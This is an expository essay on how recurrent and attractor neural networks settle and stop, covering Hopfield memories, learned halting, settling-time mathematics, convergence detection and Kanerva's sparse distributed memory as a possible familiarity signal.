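# Settling time and learned halting as a network's access to its own state

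## Networks that repeat a step until they stop

An artificial neural network is a set of simple numerical units joined by connections of different strengths. In the simplest networks, activity passes through the units once, layer by layer, and every input gets the same amount of computation. Other networks feed their activity back into themselves and repeat the same operation, so the amount of computation can vary between inputs. The repetition may end when the activity stops changing, when a rule written by an engineer cuts it off, or when a unit that has learned during training when to stop ends it. When the repetition stops can depend on how familiar the input is or how hard the problem is, so the stopping time may carry information about the network's condition. It is less clear whether the network itself can use that information.

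### A damaged pattern comes to rest

The standard example is a memory that the physicist Hopfield (1982) described in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*. It is a network of units, which he called neurons, that are each either on (1) or off (0). Any neuron can influence any other through a connection whose strength may be positive or negative. When a neuron updates, it adds up the strengths of its connections from all the neurons that are on. It turns on if the sum is above a threshold, usually zero, turns off if the sum is below the threshold, and stays as it is if the two are equal. The neurons update at random moments, without a common clock.

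To store a pattern, the network adds 1 to the connection between each pair of neurons that have the same value in the pattern, and subtracts 1 from the connection between each pair that have different values. The same connections can store several patterns because the patterns' contributions add up.

A network of eight neurons that stores one pattern, 11110000, is small enough to follow by hand. Connections within the first four neurons and within the last four are +1, and connections between the two halves are −1. The network starts from a damaged copy, 11101000, in which the fourth neuron is off and the fifth is on by mistake. The fourth neuron receives +1 from each of the first three and −1 from the fifth, for a total of 2, so it turns on. The fifth then receives −1 from each of the first four, for a total of −4, so it turns off. The other six neurons keep their values. The network has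 reached 11110000, and another round of updates changes nothing.

The network's state is the list of all eight values at one moment, and the update turns one state into the next. A state that the update leaves unchanged, such as 11110000, is a fixed point. This one is also an attractor, because nearby states move towards it, and the set of starting states that end there is its basin. The state 10001110 lies outside that basin. From there, the network runs to 00001111, the stored pattern with every value reversed, which the storage rule also makes stable as a side effect. The state 00000000 is a fixed point too, because no neuron receives any input. But switching on a single neuron sends the network to one of the two patterns, so in this small network the all-off state is not an attractor.

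Settling time is the number of updates, or the amount of time, before the network's state changes by less than a set tolerance. If the eight neurons update in order from left to right, the damaged copy above settles in one pass. Larger networks and messier starting states can take many more passes. The next section covers the mathematics of settling time.

Simulations in the 1982 paper show that a network can settle without reaching the correct memory. In networks of 30 neurons with five random memories, Hopfield altered stored patterns at random and let the networks run. When five or fewer neurons differed from the nearest memory, the network reached that memory more than 90% of the time. When twelve differed, it did so only about 20% of the time. He also started networks from completely random states. About 85% of those runs ended in a stored memory and 5% very near one, but the remaining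 10% ended in states that were also stable but had no obvious meaning.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Memories are stored in a landscape* (2024), a graphic that accompanied Hopfield's Nobel Prize, shows the process as a ball rolling downhill. Training digs a valley for each saved pattern, a damaged input places the ball on a slope, and the ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. Height represents energy, which a neuron's change of value can only lower. The picture is a good one as long as readers remember that training also creates some valleys by accident.

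### Three ways for the repetition to end

Hopfield's network stops when no further update would change any neuron's state. The guarantee that it will stop depends on symmetry, meaning that the connection from one neuron to another is as strong as the connection back. When Hopfield dropped that condition and gave 30 neurons random connections, most runs still reached a stable state. A few kept alternating between two states, and some wandered irregularly among a small group of similar states. The runs settled into these behaviors within about four times the average interval between one neuron's updates. So a network that repeats a step may have no stable state, or may have stable states but not reach one from every starting point.

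When the activity does stop by itself, no single neuron holds the information that it has stopped. The network has settled if its next state will be the same as its current one, but a neuron in Hopfield's model responds only to which other neurons are on at the moment. Its sum is the same whether the network reached the pattern just now or an hour ago. The final state also keeps no record of how the network got there. For example, 11110000 is the same eight values whether the starting copy had one error or two, so anyone who wants to know the settling time has to watch the network as it settles.

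In practice, a person or a program usually has to detect when the network has settled. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* describes Hopfield's method as going through the nodes one by one, changing a pixel from black to white if that lowers the energy, and carrying on until no further improvement is possible. Hopfield let his simulated memories run until they were stationary, which presumably means that his program compared states and ended the run when they agreed. That comparison is an outside rule called a convergence rule, which stops the iteration when successive states or outputs barely differ. A confidence rule instead stops the iteration when the current output looks certain enough. The simplest outside rule is a step count that the experimenter picks in advance.

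With any of these rules, the stopping information is in the program that runs the network, and the units have no access to it unless someone feeds it back to them. A step count chosen beforehand carries no information about the particular input, whereas the step at which a convergence rule stops the network depends on the states that input produced. Stopping a network that has settled only saves computing time, because its state would not have changed. A preset step count can stop the network before it settles, and the output then depends on the count chosen.

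The remaining possibility is to let the network learn when to stop. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) wanted to avoid having the experimenter fix the amount of computation before seeing the input. He added a halting unit to recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from step to step. After every update, this unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the state and squashes it into a number between 0 and 1. The iteration ends when the numbers from successive updates add up to almost 1 (0.99 in his experiments). The halting unit's weights are trained along with the rest of the network, with a penalty for extra steps. The number of updates the network makes for an input is called its ponder time.

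For learned halting to work, the state must contain something that distinguishes "enough" from "more", and the halting unit's learned weights determine what the unit detects in it. The engineer can also hide parts of the state from the unit. Unlike a convergence rule, the unit reads one state at a time and never compares it with the previous one, so it can end the process while the activity is still changing. Training could in principle make it sensitive to anything in the state that correlates with further steps not being worth the extra computation, and stability is only one candidate.

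Real systems can combine the three ways of stopping. Graves's design adds up numbers produced by the network and stops when the sum gets close to 1. This rule is hand-written, and only the numbers come from training. Graves also set a hard limit, usually 100 updates, because the halting unit is unreliable early in training. The trained networks stopped well before reaching that limit.

### Two questions about a system's own state

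A signal about settling or stopping informs a network about its own state only if some part of the network responds to it in a way that affects what happens next. An engineer can learn something by timing how long the network takes to settle, but that doesn't inform the network itself. Hopfield encountered this problem in 1982. In a badly overloaded memory, he found that familiar and unfamiliar starting patterns mostly differed in how fast the neurons changed at the beginning, but he added that only a separate class of neurons or devices, averaging over the whole group, could read out this difference.

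A further difficulty is that a long ponder time may mean only that the input was hard. A signal that tracks hard inputs is chiefly information about the outside world. To count as information about the network's own state, the signal should vary with what the network is doing with the input, even when the input stays the same.

If a signal passes this test, the information could be part of the state, or it could be the output of a monitor, a separate process that tracks the state and whose output depends causally on it. A later model shows why the answer is not obvious. Hopfield's *Searching for memories, Sudoku, implicit check-bits...* simulated a memory in which neurons have graded levels of activity. The active neurons are all equally active when the network recalls a memory correctly, but unevenly active when it settles into a junk state. The evenness works rather like the last digit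 of a credit card number, which lets a machine detect a mistyped number without knowing whose card it is, except that here nobody has added an extra digit.

So the settled pattern itself provides the evidence of a correct recall, without a separate label. Hopfield proposes that another brain area examines the pattern, and he allows that the area that produced it may be unable to assess its own reliability. One interpretation is that the state contains information about its own correctness and the second area merely uses it. Another is that evenness is just a property of the pattern, and the system has no information about the pattern's correctness until the second area responds. Much of what follows depends on which description is better.

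Philosophers have a related dispute about what makes a mental state conscious. Many of them start from the idea that a conscious state is one that its subject is in some way aware of being in. On a higher-order theory, this awareness is a distinct state that represents the first one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives the example of an absent-minded driver who "comes to" after miles of road without having been consciously aware of most of it. The driver must have been seeing the road, or the car would have crashed, but on this theory the driver lacked a second state, such as the thought that one is seeing a bend. On a same-order theory, which philosophers more often call "self-representational", the conscious state represents itself, as PhilPapers' *Self-representational Theories of Consciousness* explains. When someone sees the well-known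 duck-rabbit drawing as a rabbit, a single perception would, on this theory, represent a rabbit and also represent that one is having a rabbit-like experience.

A monitor reading a network's activity is somewhat similar in its wiring to the higher-order arrangement, and a settled pattern whose own features indicate that it is correct is somewhat similar to the same-order one. But on either theory, a useful stopping signal does not by itself show that a system is conscious. Higher-order thought theories, for instance, require a thought with a content such as "I am in mental state M", which is a metarepresentation, a representation of a representation as such. A number that ends a loop when it gets large enough can depend on a state without representing it as anything. Even a true belief about one's own mental state may not make that state conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy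 describes a person who works out, from a session with a psychiatrist, that they have an unconscious desire to kill their boss. This higher-order belief is correct, but because the person reached it by conscious inference, the desire may still lack the feel of a conscious one.

First-order theories hold that a perception is conscious because it is available to guide thought and action, and that it does not also have to be represented. On these theories, even a halting unit that tracked the network's state perfectly would have no bearing on whether the network is conscious. Usefulness is also weak evidence of consciousness. People with blindsight, who have lost part of the primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in the affected part of their visual field, can reach for objects there with 80% or more of normal accuracy, and can even catch a ball thrown from that side.

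## How long settling takes and how it can be detected

A network of on-off neurons is either at rest or not. When the units take graded values, the activity usually approaches a fixed point without reaching it, so the settling time depends on how close it must get to count as settled.

In the simplest case, every update shrinks the remaining distance to the fixed point by the same factor r, a number between 0 and 1. A network that starts at distance d is at distance d × r after one update, d × r² after two and d × rⁿ after n. It has come within a tolerance e once d × rⁿ is no larger than e. Taking logarithms gives the number of updates, rounded up to a whole number:

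n = ln(d/e) / ln(1/r)

With d = 1 and e = 0.001, settling takes 10 updates when r = 0.5 and 66 when r = 0.9. The number of updates grows only logarithmically with the starting distance, so doubling that distance adds one update when r is 0.5 and six or seven when r is 0.9. The shrinking factor has a large effect, especially near 1.

A program running a network usually doesn't know where the fixed point is, so it can't measure the distance to it. It can measure the size of the residual, which is how far the next update would move the state. In this simple case the residual is (1 − r) times the remaining distance, so a slow network has a small residual while still far from the fixed point. The table shows the difference for networks that start at distance 1.

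| Shrinking factor r | Updates until the state is within 0.001 of the fixed point | Updates until the next one would move it by less than 0.001 | Distance still left at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 44 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 230 | 0.1 |

At r = 0.99, a convergence rule with a tolerance of 0.001 stops the network when a tenth of the original distance remains. An engineer who knows r can correct for this by dividing the residual by 1 − r.

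Near a fixed point, a real network behaves approximately linearly, which is why Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, used such points to work out how trained recurrent networks do their tasks. The state approaches the fixed point along several directions, each with its own r, and the slowest direction eventually accounts for most of the remaining distance. For example, if the state starts at distance 1 along a direction with r = 0.5 and at 0.01 along a direction with r = 0.9, the distances after ten updates are about 0.001 and 0.0035.

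### Near the border between two basins

A state can also be slow because it starts near the border between two basins. On the border itself the pulls towards the two attractors cancel, and a state that starts exactly there reaches neither. A state at a small distance x from the border moves away from it at a speed of about k × x, where k is the rate of escape. The distance therefore grows exponentially. If a is the distance at which the outcome is fixed, the state gets there after a time of

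(1/k) ln(a/x)

With k and a both equal to 1, a start at x = 0.1 takes 2.3 time units and a start at x = 0.001 takes 6.9. *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks* (2014) derives the formula for the neighborhood of a saddle, a fixed point that attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others. The derivation uses a linear system, but the conclusion also holds for nonlinear systems if the state passes close enough to the saddle. *Critical Slowing Down along the Separatrix of Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition* (2022) found the same logarithmic growth in the time to reach a final state in a simulated competition between rabbits and sheep, where one outcome is extinction.

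No deadline is long enough for a network to settle into one of two attractors from every starting state. Lamport (1984) argued the general case from continuity alone in *Buridan's Principle*, using the old story of an ass that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. An ass that starts at either bale stays there. If its position after an hour depends continuously on where it started, then some starting points must leave it between the bales after an hour, and the same is true for a day or a year. Lamport concluded that nothing can make a discrete decision about a continuous input within a bounded time, and settling into one of two attractors is such a decision.

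Very long delays are rare, however. If starting points are spread evenly between the border and the distance a, the formula implies that the fraction still undecided at time t is e^(−kt), which halves at regular intervals. Computer engineers have measured this in flip-flops, circuits that store one bit by settling into one of two states. A flip-flop occasionally stays between the two for a while. *Rhythms of Memory and Bits on Edge* (2011) describes detecting this by copying the flip-flop's value into two others and checking whether they disagree, since an in-between value can lead one copy to settle at 0 and the other at 1. The probability of disagreement fell roughly exponentially with waiting time, with a half-life close to one nanosecond in silicon chips, which corresponds to a k of about 0.7 per nanosecond.

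Noise shortens the wait by pushing a state off the border. In the noisy two-basin systems of *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation*, the typical time to leave a saddle is proportional to the logarithm of the noise level, so even very weak noise sets an approximate limit on the wait. Once a state's starting distance from the border is smaller than a typical push, starting even closer should hardly lengthen the wait. Settling time in a noisy network can therefore separate clear cases from close ones, but it probably can't rank the closest.

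### What a step count leaves out

A network that settles in ten updates may have started at distance 1 from its settled state and halved that distance at each update. It may also have started just under 0.0029 away and shrunk the distance by only a tenth each time. The count alone isn't enough to tell which happened. If the distance represents how unusual the input is, the same count fits a very unusual input and a nearly perfect one.

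Escape times have the same problem. A start at 0.001 from the border with k = 1 takes 6.9 time units, and so does a start at 0.1 with k = 1/3. In most real runs, the state first leaves the neighborhood of a border and then approaches an attractor, so the total time combines both delays. Sussillo and Barak give a small two-variable system with attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at (0, 0). Their equations give an escape rate from the saddle of about 0.37. Starting ten times closer to the border therefore adds about 6.3 time units, while a tolerance ten times stricter adds between two and three. The total doesn't show how much time the state spent leaving the border and how much it spent on the final approach.

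If two inputs lead a network with fixed weights to the same attractor, the run that takes more updates to settle started further away, provided both starts are close enough to the attractor that the distance shrinks by the same factor at each update. This comparison fails if the inputs lead to different attractors, since each attractor has its own factor. It also fails in networks that receive the input at every update, because the input can then change both the factor and the end point.

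Another solution is to measure how far the state moves at each update, as well as counting the updates. In the two ten-update runs above, the first update moves the state by 0.5 in one case and by less than 0.0003 in the other. The ratio between successive movements gives r directly, and d can then be calculated from r and the count. Hopfield observed that familiar and unfamiliar patterns differ in how fast neurons change at the beginning of a run, which the count alone does not record.

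An observer needs more than the iteration count to tell what a network did as it settled. *On stability and associative recall of memories in attractor neural networks* (Sampath and Srivastava, 2020) uses three terms for a Hopfield network that reaches a stored pattern. Given the stored pattern itself, the network "retrieves" it if it reproduces the pattern in a single iteration and "recognizes" it if the pattern comes back only after several. If the network starts from a damaged version and reaches the stored pattern, this is "recall". Three iterations could therefore be recognition or recall. The experimenter can tell which because they chose the input and have a list of the stored patterns, but the network has neither piece of information in a separate form.

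### Detecting that nothing is changing

A network has settled when its state stops changing, so a device that detects settling needs more than the current activity values. It can store the previous state and subtract it from the current one. It can read the residual, which is the change the next update would make. Or it can use a clock and assume the network has settled after a fixed time, which works only if someone already knows how long such networks take. To measure the settling time itself, the device needs a clock or counter whichever method it uses.

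Comparing a network's state with a stored copy can mislead if the copy comes from the wrong moment. Some of Hopfield's networks with random connections kept alternating between two states, so a program that compared every second state would find no difference and stop, although the network never settles. *Benefits of Stabilization versus Rollback in Self-Stabilizing Graph-Based Applications* (2020), which deals with computations spread over many machines, describes a detector that would catch this. It reads the state of every node twice and checks that both the values and the times they were last modified are the same, so a value that changed and changed back would fail the check.

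Access to the residual sounds like a luxury, yet in one common type of network every unit has a piece of it. Sussillo and Barak's recurrent networks run in continuous time, and each unit follows the rule

rate of change of activity = drive − activity

where the drive is the weighted input from the other units and from outside. When a unit's activity equals its drive, it stops changing. The difference between the two is a local residual, and no stored copy is necessary to produce it, because it is the very quantity that moves the unit.

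One problem is that the unit doesn't pass this difference on. Other units receive a signal that depends on its activity, so they get the same signal whether it is at rest at 0.6 or passing through 0.6. To detect the difference, the network needs extra wiring, such as a second unit that follows the first with a short delay. Subtracting the delayed activity from the current activity gives roughly the rate of change times the delay. The delayed activity is again a stored copy, though one that takes very few resources to keep.

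The other limitation of a local residual is that it covers only one unit. In the eight-neuron memory from the previous section, the damaged pattern 11101000 has two neurons with the wrong values. The fourth is off although its inputs add up to 2, and the fifth is on although its inputs add up to −3. The other six already have the values their inputs would give them, so an observer who checked one neuron at random would have a three in four chance of finding nothing to correct, even though the network hasn't settled.

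Sussillo and Barak measure change across the whole network with a single number, q, which is half the sum of the squared rates of change of all the units. It is zero only at a fixed point. No unit in the network receives this sum unless someone builds one that takes in all the local residuals. The way the rates are combined also affects which states a threshold can separate. In a network of 1,000 units, q is 0.5 if one unit changes at a rate of 1 while the rest are still, and 0.45 if every unit changes at a rate of 0.03. A threshold on q treats these two conditions as nearly the same, whereas a threshold on the fastest unit separates them by a factor of more than thirty.

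With graded activity, detecting settling requires a threshold, and any setting can fail. Trained networks have what Sussillo and Barak call slow points, where q is small but not zero and the state drifts past without stopping. If the threshold is too loose, these points are counted as settled. In a noisy network, a threshold below the noise level may never be met.

Even q = 0 doesn't guarantee that the network has reached an attractor. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits, which requires eight stable states. They searched for states where q = 0 and found 26. Eight were the memories, and the other 18 were unstable, most of them saddles that the network uses to switch between memories. As they weakened the input pulse that flips a bit, the state passed closer to a saddle, where the activity almost stops before speeding up again.

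This affects the very runs in which a long settling time is supposed to indicate indecision. In the escape formula with k = 1, a state that starts at x = 0.0009 moves at a speed of 0.0009. A rule that stops the network when its speed falls below 0.001 therefore stops it immediately, about seven time units before the outcome is fixed, and the most undecided input gets the shortest recorded settling time. An immediate stop also requires the state to be nearly still in all other directions, which it often won't be at the start, but a path that slows down near a saddle triggers the same rule a little later.

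The usual safeguard is to require the state to stay nearly still for a while before counting it as settled. A state near a saddle eventually moves away, so a detector that waits long enough will register the movement, but the wait needed depends on x, which the detector has no access to. Adding an "I can't decide yet" output doesn't solve the problem. Lamport gives the example of a driver at a railroad crossing who resolves to stop whenever he can't tell whether it is safe to cross. This "merely pushes the decision back one level", because the driver now has to decide whether he can decide. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) describes the same limit in electronics, where no digital circuit can reliably avoid, resolve or detect a value that stays between 0 and 1.

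In practice, engineers wait until the probability of failure is negligible. For a network simulated on an ordinary computer, the final comparison with a threshold is reliable because the computer's clock ensures that it compares stored digits rather than a drifting voltage. The limit on detection matters more for brains and analog hardware, where the detector is a physical system that must also settle.

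### When every part seems to be at rest

Programmers who spread a long calculation over many processors must pool information from all of them to detect convergence. Each processor repeatedly updates its own part of the state, and the calculation should stop when the whole state has converged. For methods in which the processors don't wait for each other, *Convergence Detection of Asynchronous Iterations based on Modified Recursive Doubling* (2019) writes the stopping condition as a test on the residual and identifies collecting the pieces of that residual as the main difficulty. *Asynchronous One-Level and Two-Level Domain Decomposition Solvers* (2018) explains what can go wrong when a master process simply adds up the local contributions as they arrive. If the master updates the sum too rarely, the calculation continues after it has converged. The master can also detect convergence when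 the calculation hasn't converged, because a local contribution can rise again after falling.

A calculation may not have settled even when every processor is at rest at the same moment, because a message still on its way can disturb a processor that had converged. *Asynchronous iterative computations with Web information retrieval structures*, which computes the importance of web pages, handles this with a separate monitor. Processors notify the monitor when they converge and again if they start changing, and it stops the calculation only after the convergence has persisted. Neural networks with delays in their connections have the same problem, since a unit can be in balance with its inputs before a change elsewhere has reached it.

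Some stronger results in this field show that the parts have no way to detect that the whole has come to rest. They concern self-stabilizing systems, which Dijkstra introduced in 1974. Such a system must reach a legitimate condition from any initial state, including one that a fault has scrambled. Hopfield's memory is similar in that it reaches a stable state from any start, although that state may not be one of its stored memories. The lecture notes *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) add that self-stabilizing algorithms never really end. At best they become "silent", which means that the machines keep checking each other but the checks no longer change anything. A settled Hopfield network is silent in this sense because its neurons keep adding up their inputs and getting the same answer.

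The machines can't detect success because the system can start in any state. *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* (2016) gives the core of the argument. If the machines were allowed to stop communicating once they had finished, the system could start with all of them stopped, and they would have solved the problem without exchanging any messages, which is impossible for a distributed problem. Any "finished" mark in a machine's memory might be part of the scrambled start, so no machine can rely on it.

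An outside observer can still detect that a system has stabilized. Beauquier, Pilard and Rozoy (2005) describe an earlier proposal by Lin and Simon that puts an observing process at every node, and they show that a single observing process at one node is enough for a large class of problems. This observer never gives a false alarm, eventually detects stabilization, and doesn't interfere with what it observes. According to the *Self-Stabilization Bibliography*, an observer outside a ring of machines can deduce that the ring is in order in less time than the ring may need in the worst case to get there. Blin, Johnen and colleagues instead build a detecting algorithm that must work correctly from the first moment, whatever state it starts in, and that watches another algorithm until it has gone silent. In Lin and Simon's design, the observing processes sit on the same nodes as the process they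 observe, so a monitor can be a separate process without being in a separate place. The two are easy to confuse in brains and neural networks.

A second family of results, on population protocols, helps show how far the comparison goes. A population protocol is a network of identical simple agents that meet in random pairs and update their states, and it can model sensor networks or chemical reactions. Doty and Eftekhari (2018), in *Efficient size estimation and impossibility of termination in uniform dense population protocols*, distinguish protocols that only converge on the right answer from those that also signal when they have. They prove that, for almost any interesting task, agents can't produce a reliable signal if they start in large groups that each share a state and have no information about their total number, however much memory they have. The result no longer holds if one agent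 starts as a leader, or if each agent starts with a suitable number to count up to.

*Counting in Population Protocols on Graphs* (Berenbrink, Elsässer and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can meet only along the links of an unknown network. The agents count themselves, and every agent very probably ends up with the correct total, but even with a leader, none can detect that its number is final. The proof takes a small network in which the agents stop correctly and attaches it to a much larger one by a single link. There is a fair chance that no agents meet across that link until those in the small part have finished. Those agents then stop with the wrong total, because their meetings have been the same as if the larger part didn't exist.

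A neural network is rarely in this position, because its size is fixed and its designer knows the wiring and can connect one unit to all the others or give it a counter. The proofs therefore show which resources make detection possible, not that a neural network can't detect its own settling. A plain recurrent network may lack these resources until someone adds them or training produces them. The embedding argument also applies to any part of a network that is weakly connected to the rest. Such a part can settle, and show every local sign of having settled, while the rest is still changing.

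### What a weighted sum cannot separate

Suppose a designer connects one unit to all the others. The simplest such unit computes its output as Graves's halting unit does, by taking a weighted sum of the activity values, adding a constant, and applying an S-shaped function called a sigmoid. Graves's design adds up these outputs over successive updates before it stops, but suppose this unit judges each state separately and accepts it as settled when the output is above some threshold. Because the sigmoid always rises, the output is above its threshold exactly when the weighted sum is above a corresponding threshold. The accepted states are therefore all those on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space.

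The states the unit accepts form a half-space, so if it accepts two states, it also accepts every state on the straight line between them. Suppose the network has two opposite fixed points, s and −s. Let w·s be the weighted sum at s, b the constant and c the threshold. The unit accepts both fixed points only if w·s + b ≥ c and −w·s + b ≥ c. Adding the two conditions and halving gives b ≥ c. At the midpoint 0, where every activity value is zero, the unit computes b, so it accepts that state as well. If the unit's output is 0.9 at both fixed points, it is also 0.9 at the midpoint, whatever its weights.

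Sussillo and Barak's two-variable system has this layout, with s = (1, ½). A linear reader that accepts both attractors must also accept (½, ¼) and the saddle at (0, 0), which both lie on the line between them. At (½, ¼), the first variable is still growing at a rate of about 0.19, so the system is far from rest. At the saddle, the outcome is still undecided. A residual test would correctly reject (½, ¼), but it would also accept the saddle because the residual is zero there.

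On-off neurons have the same problem, even though they can't take the halfway values. In the eight-neuron memory, the stored pattern 11110000 and its reversal 00001111 are both attractors. Any state and its reversal together switch on each neuron exactly once, so their two weighted sums add up to the same total for every such pair. If that total is large enough for the unit to accept both attractors, the unit must accept at least one state in every pair. It therefore accepts at least 128 of the 256 possible states, although only three of the 256 are fixed points.

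The limit applies to a single linear reader that must recognize several fixed points at once. A unit can often detect settling tolerably well if it needs to recognize only one fixed point, or if all the fixed points it accepts lie to one side of the states the network passes through on the way. Whether a real network's states are arranged this way has to be measured. In a small looped language model, Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, found that a rule comparing successive outputs reached full quality after 4.94 loops on average, while a linear reader of single states needed 7.99. That fits the argument, but the linear reader could also have needed more loops because of how Logan trained it.

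A nonlinear reader does not have this limit. With two intermediate units, one that switches on near s and one that switches on near −s, an output unit can respond when either is on and stay off at the midpoint and at (½, ¼). This reader has to learn each destination it detects. A more general reader would compute the residual. If the update is a fixed function of the state and the input, the current state and input determine whether the next update would change anything, so the reader doesn't need a stored copy of an earlier state. It must, however, reproduce the update, which in the worst case takes a second copy of the network's connections.

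The alternative is to keep the reader linear and change the state. Suppose the network has one more unit, whose activity climbs from 0 to 1 as the others come to rest. The fixed points are now (s, 1) and (−s, 1), and the undecided state is (0, 0). A linear reader that uses only the extra unit's activity, with a threshold of ½, classifies all three correctly. It still accepts the midpoint of the two fixed points, now (0, 1), as settled, but the network never reaches that state if the extra unit works properly. Training a halting unit together with the network can produce something similar without anyone designing it, because the network can learn states that the unit can separate.

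The progress signal in a network's state might, however, track something other than settling. For example, a value that rises by a tenth at every update would also let a linear reader stop the network, but always after the same number of steps, and it would contain no information about whether the rest of the activity had settled. An experimenter can distinguish the two by running the network on the same input from several starting states. A value that tracks settling should rise early when the network starts near its fixed point and late when it starts far away, while a counter should rise on the same schedule every time.

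## Familiarity signals in associative memories

If an associative memory isn't overloaded, its stored patterns are fixed points, so it should settle sooner from a pattern it has stored than from one it hasn't. Settling time might therefore work as a familiarity signal. LibreTexts' *Familiarity and Recognition Memory* describes familiarity in people as a single graded value for how well known something seems, whereas recollection brings back details of an earlier encounter. One proposal linking this feeling to settling speed comes from sparse distributed memory, a mathematical model of human long-term memory that Kanerva set out in a 1988 book, *Sparse distributed memory*.

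### Reading until a word retrieves itself

Kanerva's memory stores long strings of ones and zeros, called words. In his standard example, each word has 1,000 bits. The distance between two words is the number of bits in which they differ, and two random words are nearly always about 500 bits apart. Words also serve as addresses. No machine could have a storage location for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible addresses, so the example has one million locations with randomly chosen addresses.

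To write a word, the memory activates every location whose address is within 451 bits of it, which is about 1,000 locations. Each location has one counter per bit. A 1 in the word raises the corresponding counter by one, and a 0 lowers it by one. *Sparse Distributed Memory Prototype* (Flynn, Kanerva and colleagues, 1988) gives an example with eight bits. If 10010011 and 10000011 go into the same location, its counters end up at +2, −2, −2, 0, −2, −2, +2 and +2. The location keeps the bits the two words share but has no record of the fourth bit, where they differ.

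To read a word, the memory activates the locations within 451 bits of a cue and adds up their counters bit by bit. It returns a 1 where the total is positive and a 0 where it is negative. A damaged cue activates some of the locations that contain the original word. That word's contributions to the totals add up across these locations, while contributions from the other words stored there vary randomly in sign and mostly cancel out.

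The retrieved word usually has fewer errors than the cue, so it can serve as the next cue. Kanerva (1992), in *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models*, shows this with 256-bit words drawn as pictures on a 16-by-16 grid. He stored nine pictures of a circle, each with 20% noise, and used a tenth such picture as the cue. The memory returned a fairly clean circle. That circle retrieved an even cleaner one, which was a fixed point of the process because it retrieved itself.

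However, Kanerva never stored the clean circle. The memory built it as a prototype from nine noisy examples. It settles immediately when given the prototype, but presumably needs an extra read or two when given any of the nine stored pictures. If settling speed measured familiarity, the prototype would therefore count as more familiar than any picture that was stored.

### The critical distance

When the cue is too far from the stored word, reading returns a word that is even farther from it. Kanerva calls this limit the critical distance, "the distance beyond which divergence is more likely than convergence." It is 209 bits in the standard example, with 10,000 random words stored once each.

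Brogliato, Chada and Linhares (2014), in *Sparse distributed memory*, explain the arithmetic. Each of the 10,000 words went into about 1,000 of the million locations, so an average location contains ten words. A cue 200 bits from its target activates about 1,000 locations, and 97 of these also contain the target. For any one bit, the read therefore counts 97 votes for the correct value and 9,903 votes from unrelated words, which are as good as coin tosses. The correct value gets about 5,048 of the 10,000 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 50. It wins the majority between 83% and 84% of the time, which leaves about 165 wrong bits where the cue had 200. (Brogliato and colleagues round this to 170.)

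For a cue 209 bits away, the number of shared locations falls to 87 and the same calculation gives about 191 wrong bits. That is still slightly fewer than in the cue, so this simplified version puts the border a little beyond Kanerva's figure. The border is sharp because each read roughly triples the distance between the current word and the border, as nine more errors in the cue produce about 26 more in the result.

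This is the same kind of growth as near any border between two basins. Brogliato and colleagues point out that the expected time to converge is infinite at the critical distance. But distances here are whole numbers of bits, and a cue one bit inside the border would on average be about 80 bits inside it after four reads. Their simulations fit this estimate, since six reads gave much better results than one, but forty were hardly better than six. The number of reads therefore has only a few useful values, which makes it a coarse signal.

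In the simulations, the border was also a band in which some cues reached the target and others didn't. Chance explains at least part of this. If the bits err independently, the number of errors after one read varies by about 13 around its average, which is enough to move a cue near the border across it.

The critical distance also depends on how full the memory is. *A View of Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory* (Denning, 1986) puts it at about half the activation radius when there are more than a hundred locations per stored word, and at zero when there are about ten. The simulated memories filled up sooner. With a million locations, the theoretical capacity is slightly under 100,000 words, but the critical distance was already very small after 40,000. Brogliato and colleagues suspect that the memory fills unevenly, because one word may activate 900 locations and another 1,100. Once the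 critical distance reaches zero, even a perfect copy of a stored word leads away from it, so convergence can't identify the word as familiar.

Rehearsal has the opposite effect. When the researchers stored the target twice, the critical distance increased sharply, and it kept growing until it leveled off at around six copies. In the arithmetic above, a second copy cuts the errors after one read of the 200-bit cue from about 165 to about 25. The researchers use the effect of rehearsal to explain why experts recognize things so quickly from few clues. Fast convergence therefore has at least two possible causes, a good cue and a well-rehearsed word, and the number of reads doesn't distinguish between them. The designer's choice of activation radius also matters. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives one radius for storing the most words and another for tolerating the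 most noise in the cue.

### Knowing that one knows

Lecture slides that summarize the model, *Sparse Distributed Memory*, suggest that "knowing that one knows may be indicated by fast convergence." They link the tip-of-the-tongue state to the critical point, where the memory may or may not recover the word.

For this to work, something outside the storage locations has to compare successive words, because the locations contain only counters. Denning describes a larger machine around the memory in which a part called the Focus could do this. The Focus receives sensory input together with each pattern the memory returns, and has a short-term store for perhaps seven recent patterns. In such a machine, "knowing that one knows" would be the result of a comparison in the Focus.

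The proposal has trouble explaining how people can feel that they know an answer they can't recall, which is the most obvious case of knowing that one knows. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) summarize the standard finding that, when recall fails, this feeling predicts later recognition more accurately than chance but far from perfectly. Completed convergence can't be the source of the feeling, because it would have delivered the answer. The source might be an early sign, such as successive words getting closer together over the first few reads, but that is a different signal from the time to converge.

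The tip-of-the-tongue state is a mixed case. In *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, Brown and McNeill read people definitions of rare English words and asked for the words. People who couldn't quite recall a word often knew some of its letters, its number of syllables and where the stress fell. This information was more accurate when they were closer to recalling the word. Kanerva's memory produces similar partial information. A word 209 bits from the target has about 79% of its bits right, compared with 50% for a random word, and the share rises as reading converges.

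The model is less convincing on how long the tip-of-the-tongue state lasts. Brogliato and colleagues say that people seem to "fall into" the state as if it were an attractor. But words on either side of the critical distance move away from it, which is the opposite of what happens near an attractor. A run can stay there only if it keeps landing almost exactly at that distance, and by the estimate above most runs would leave after a few reads. A longer-lasting state would need some other mechanism, such as a search that repeatedly restarts from similar cues.

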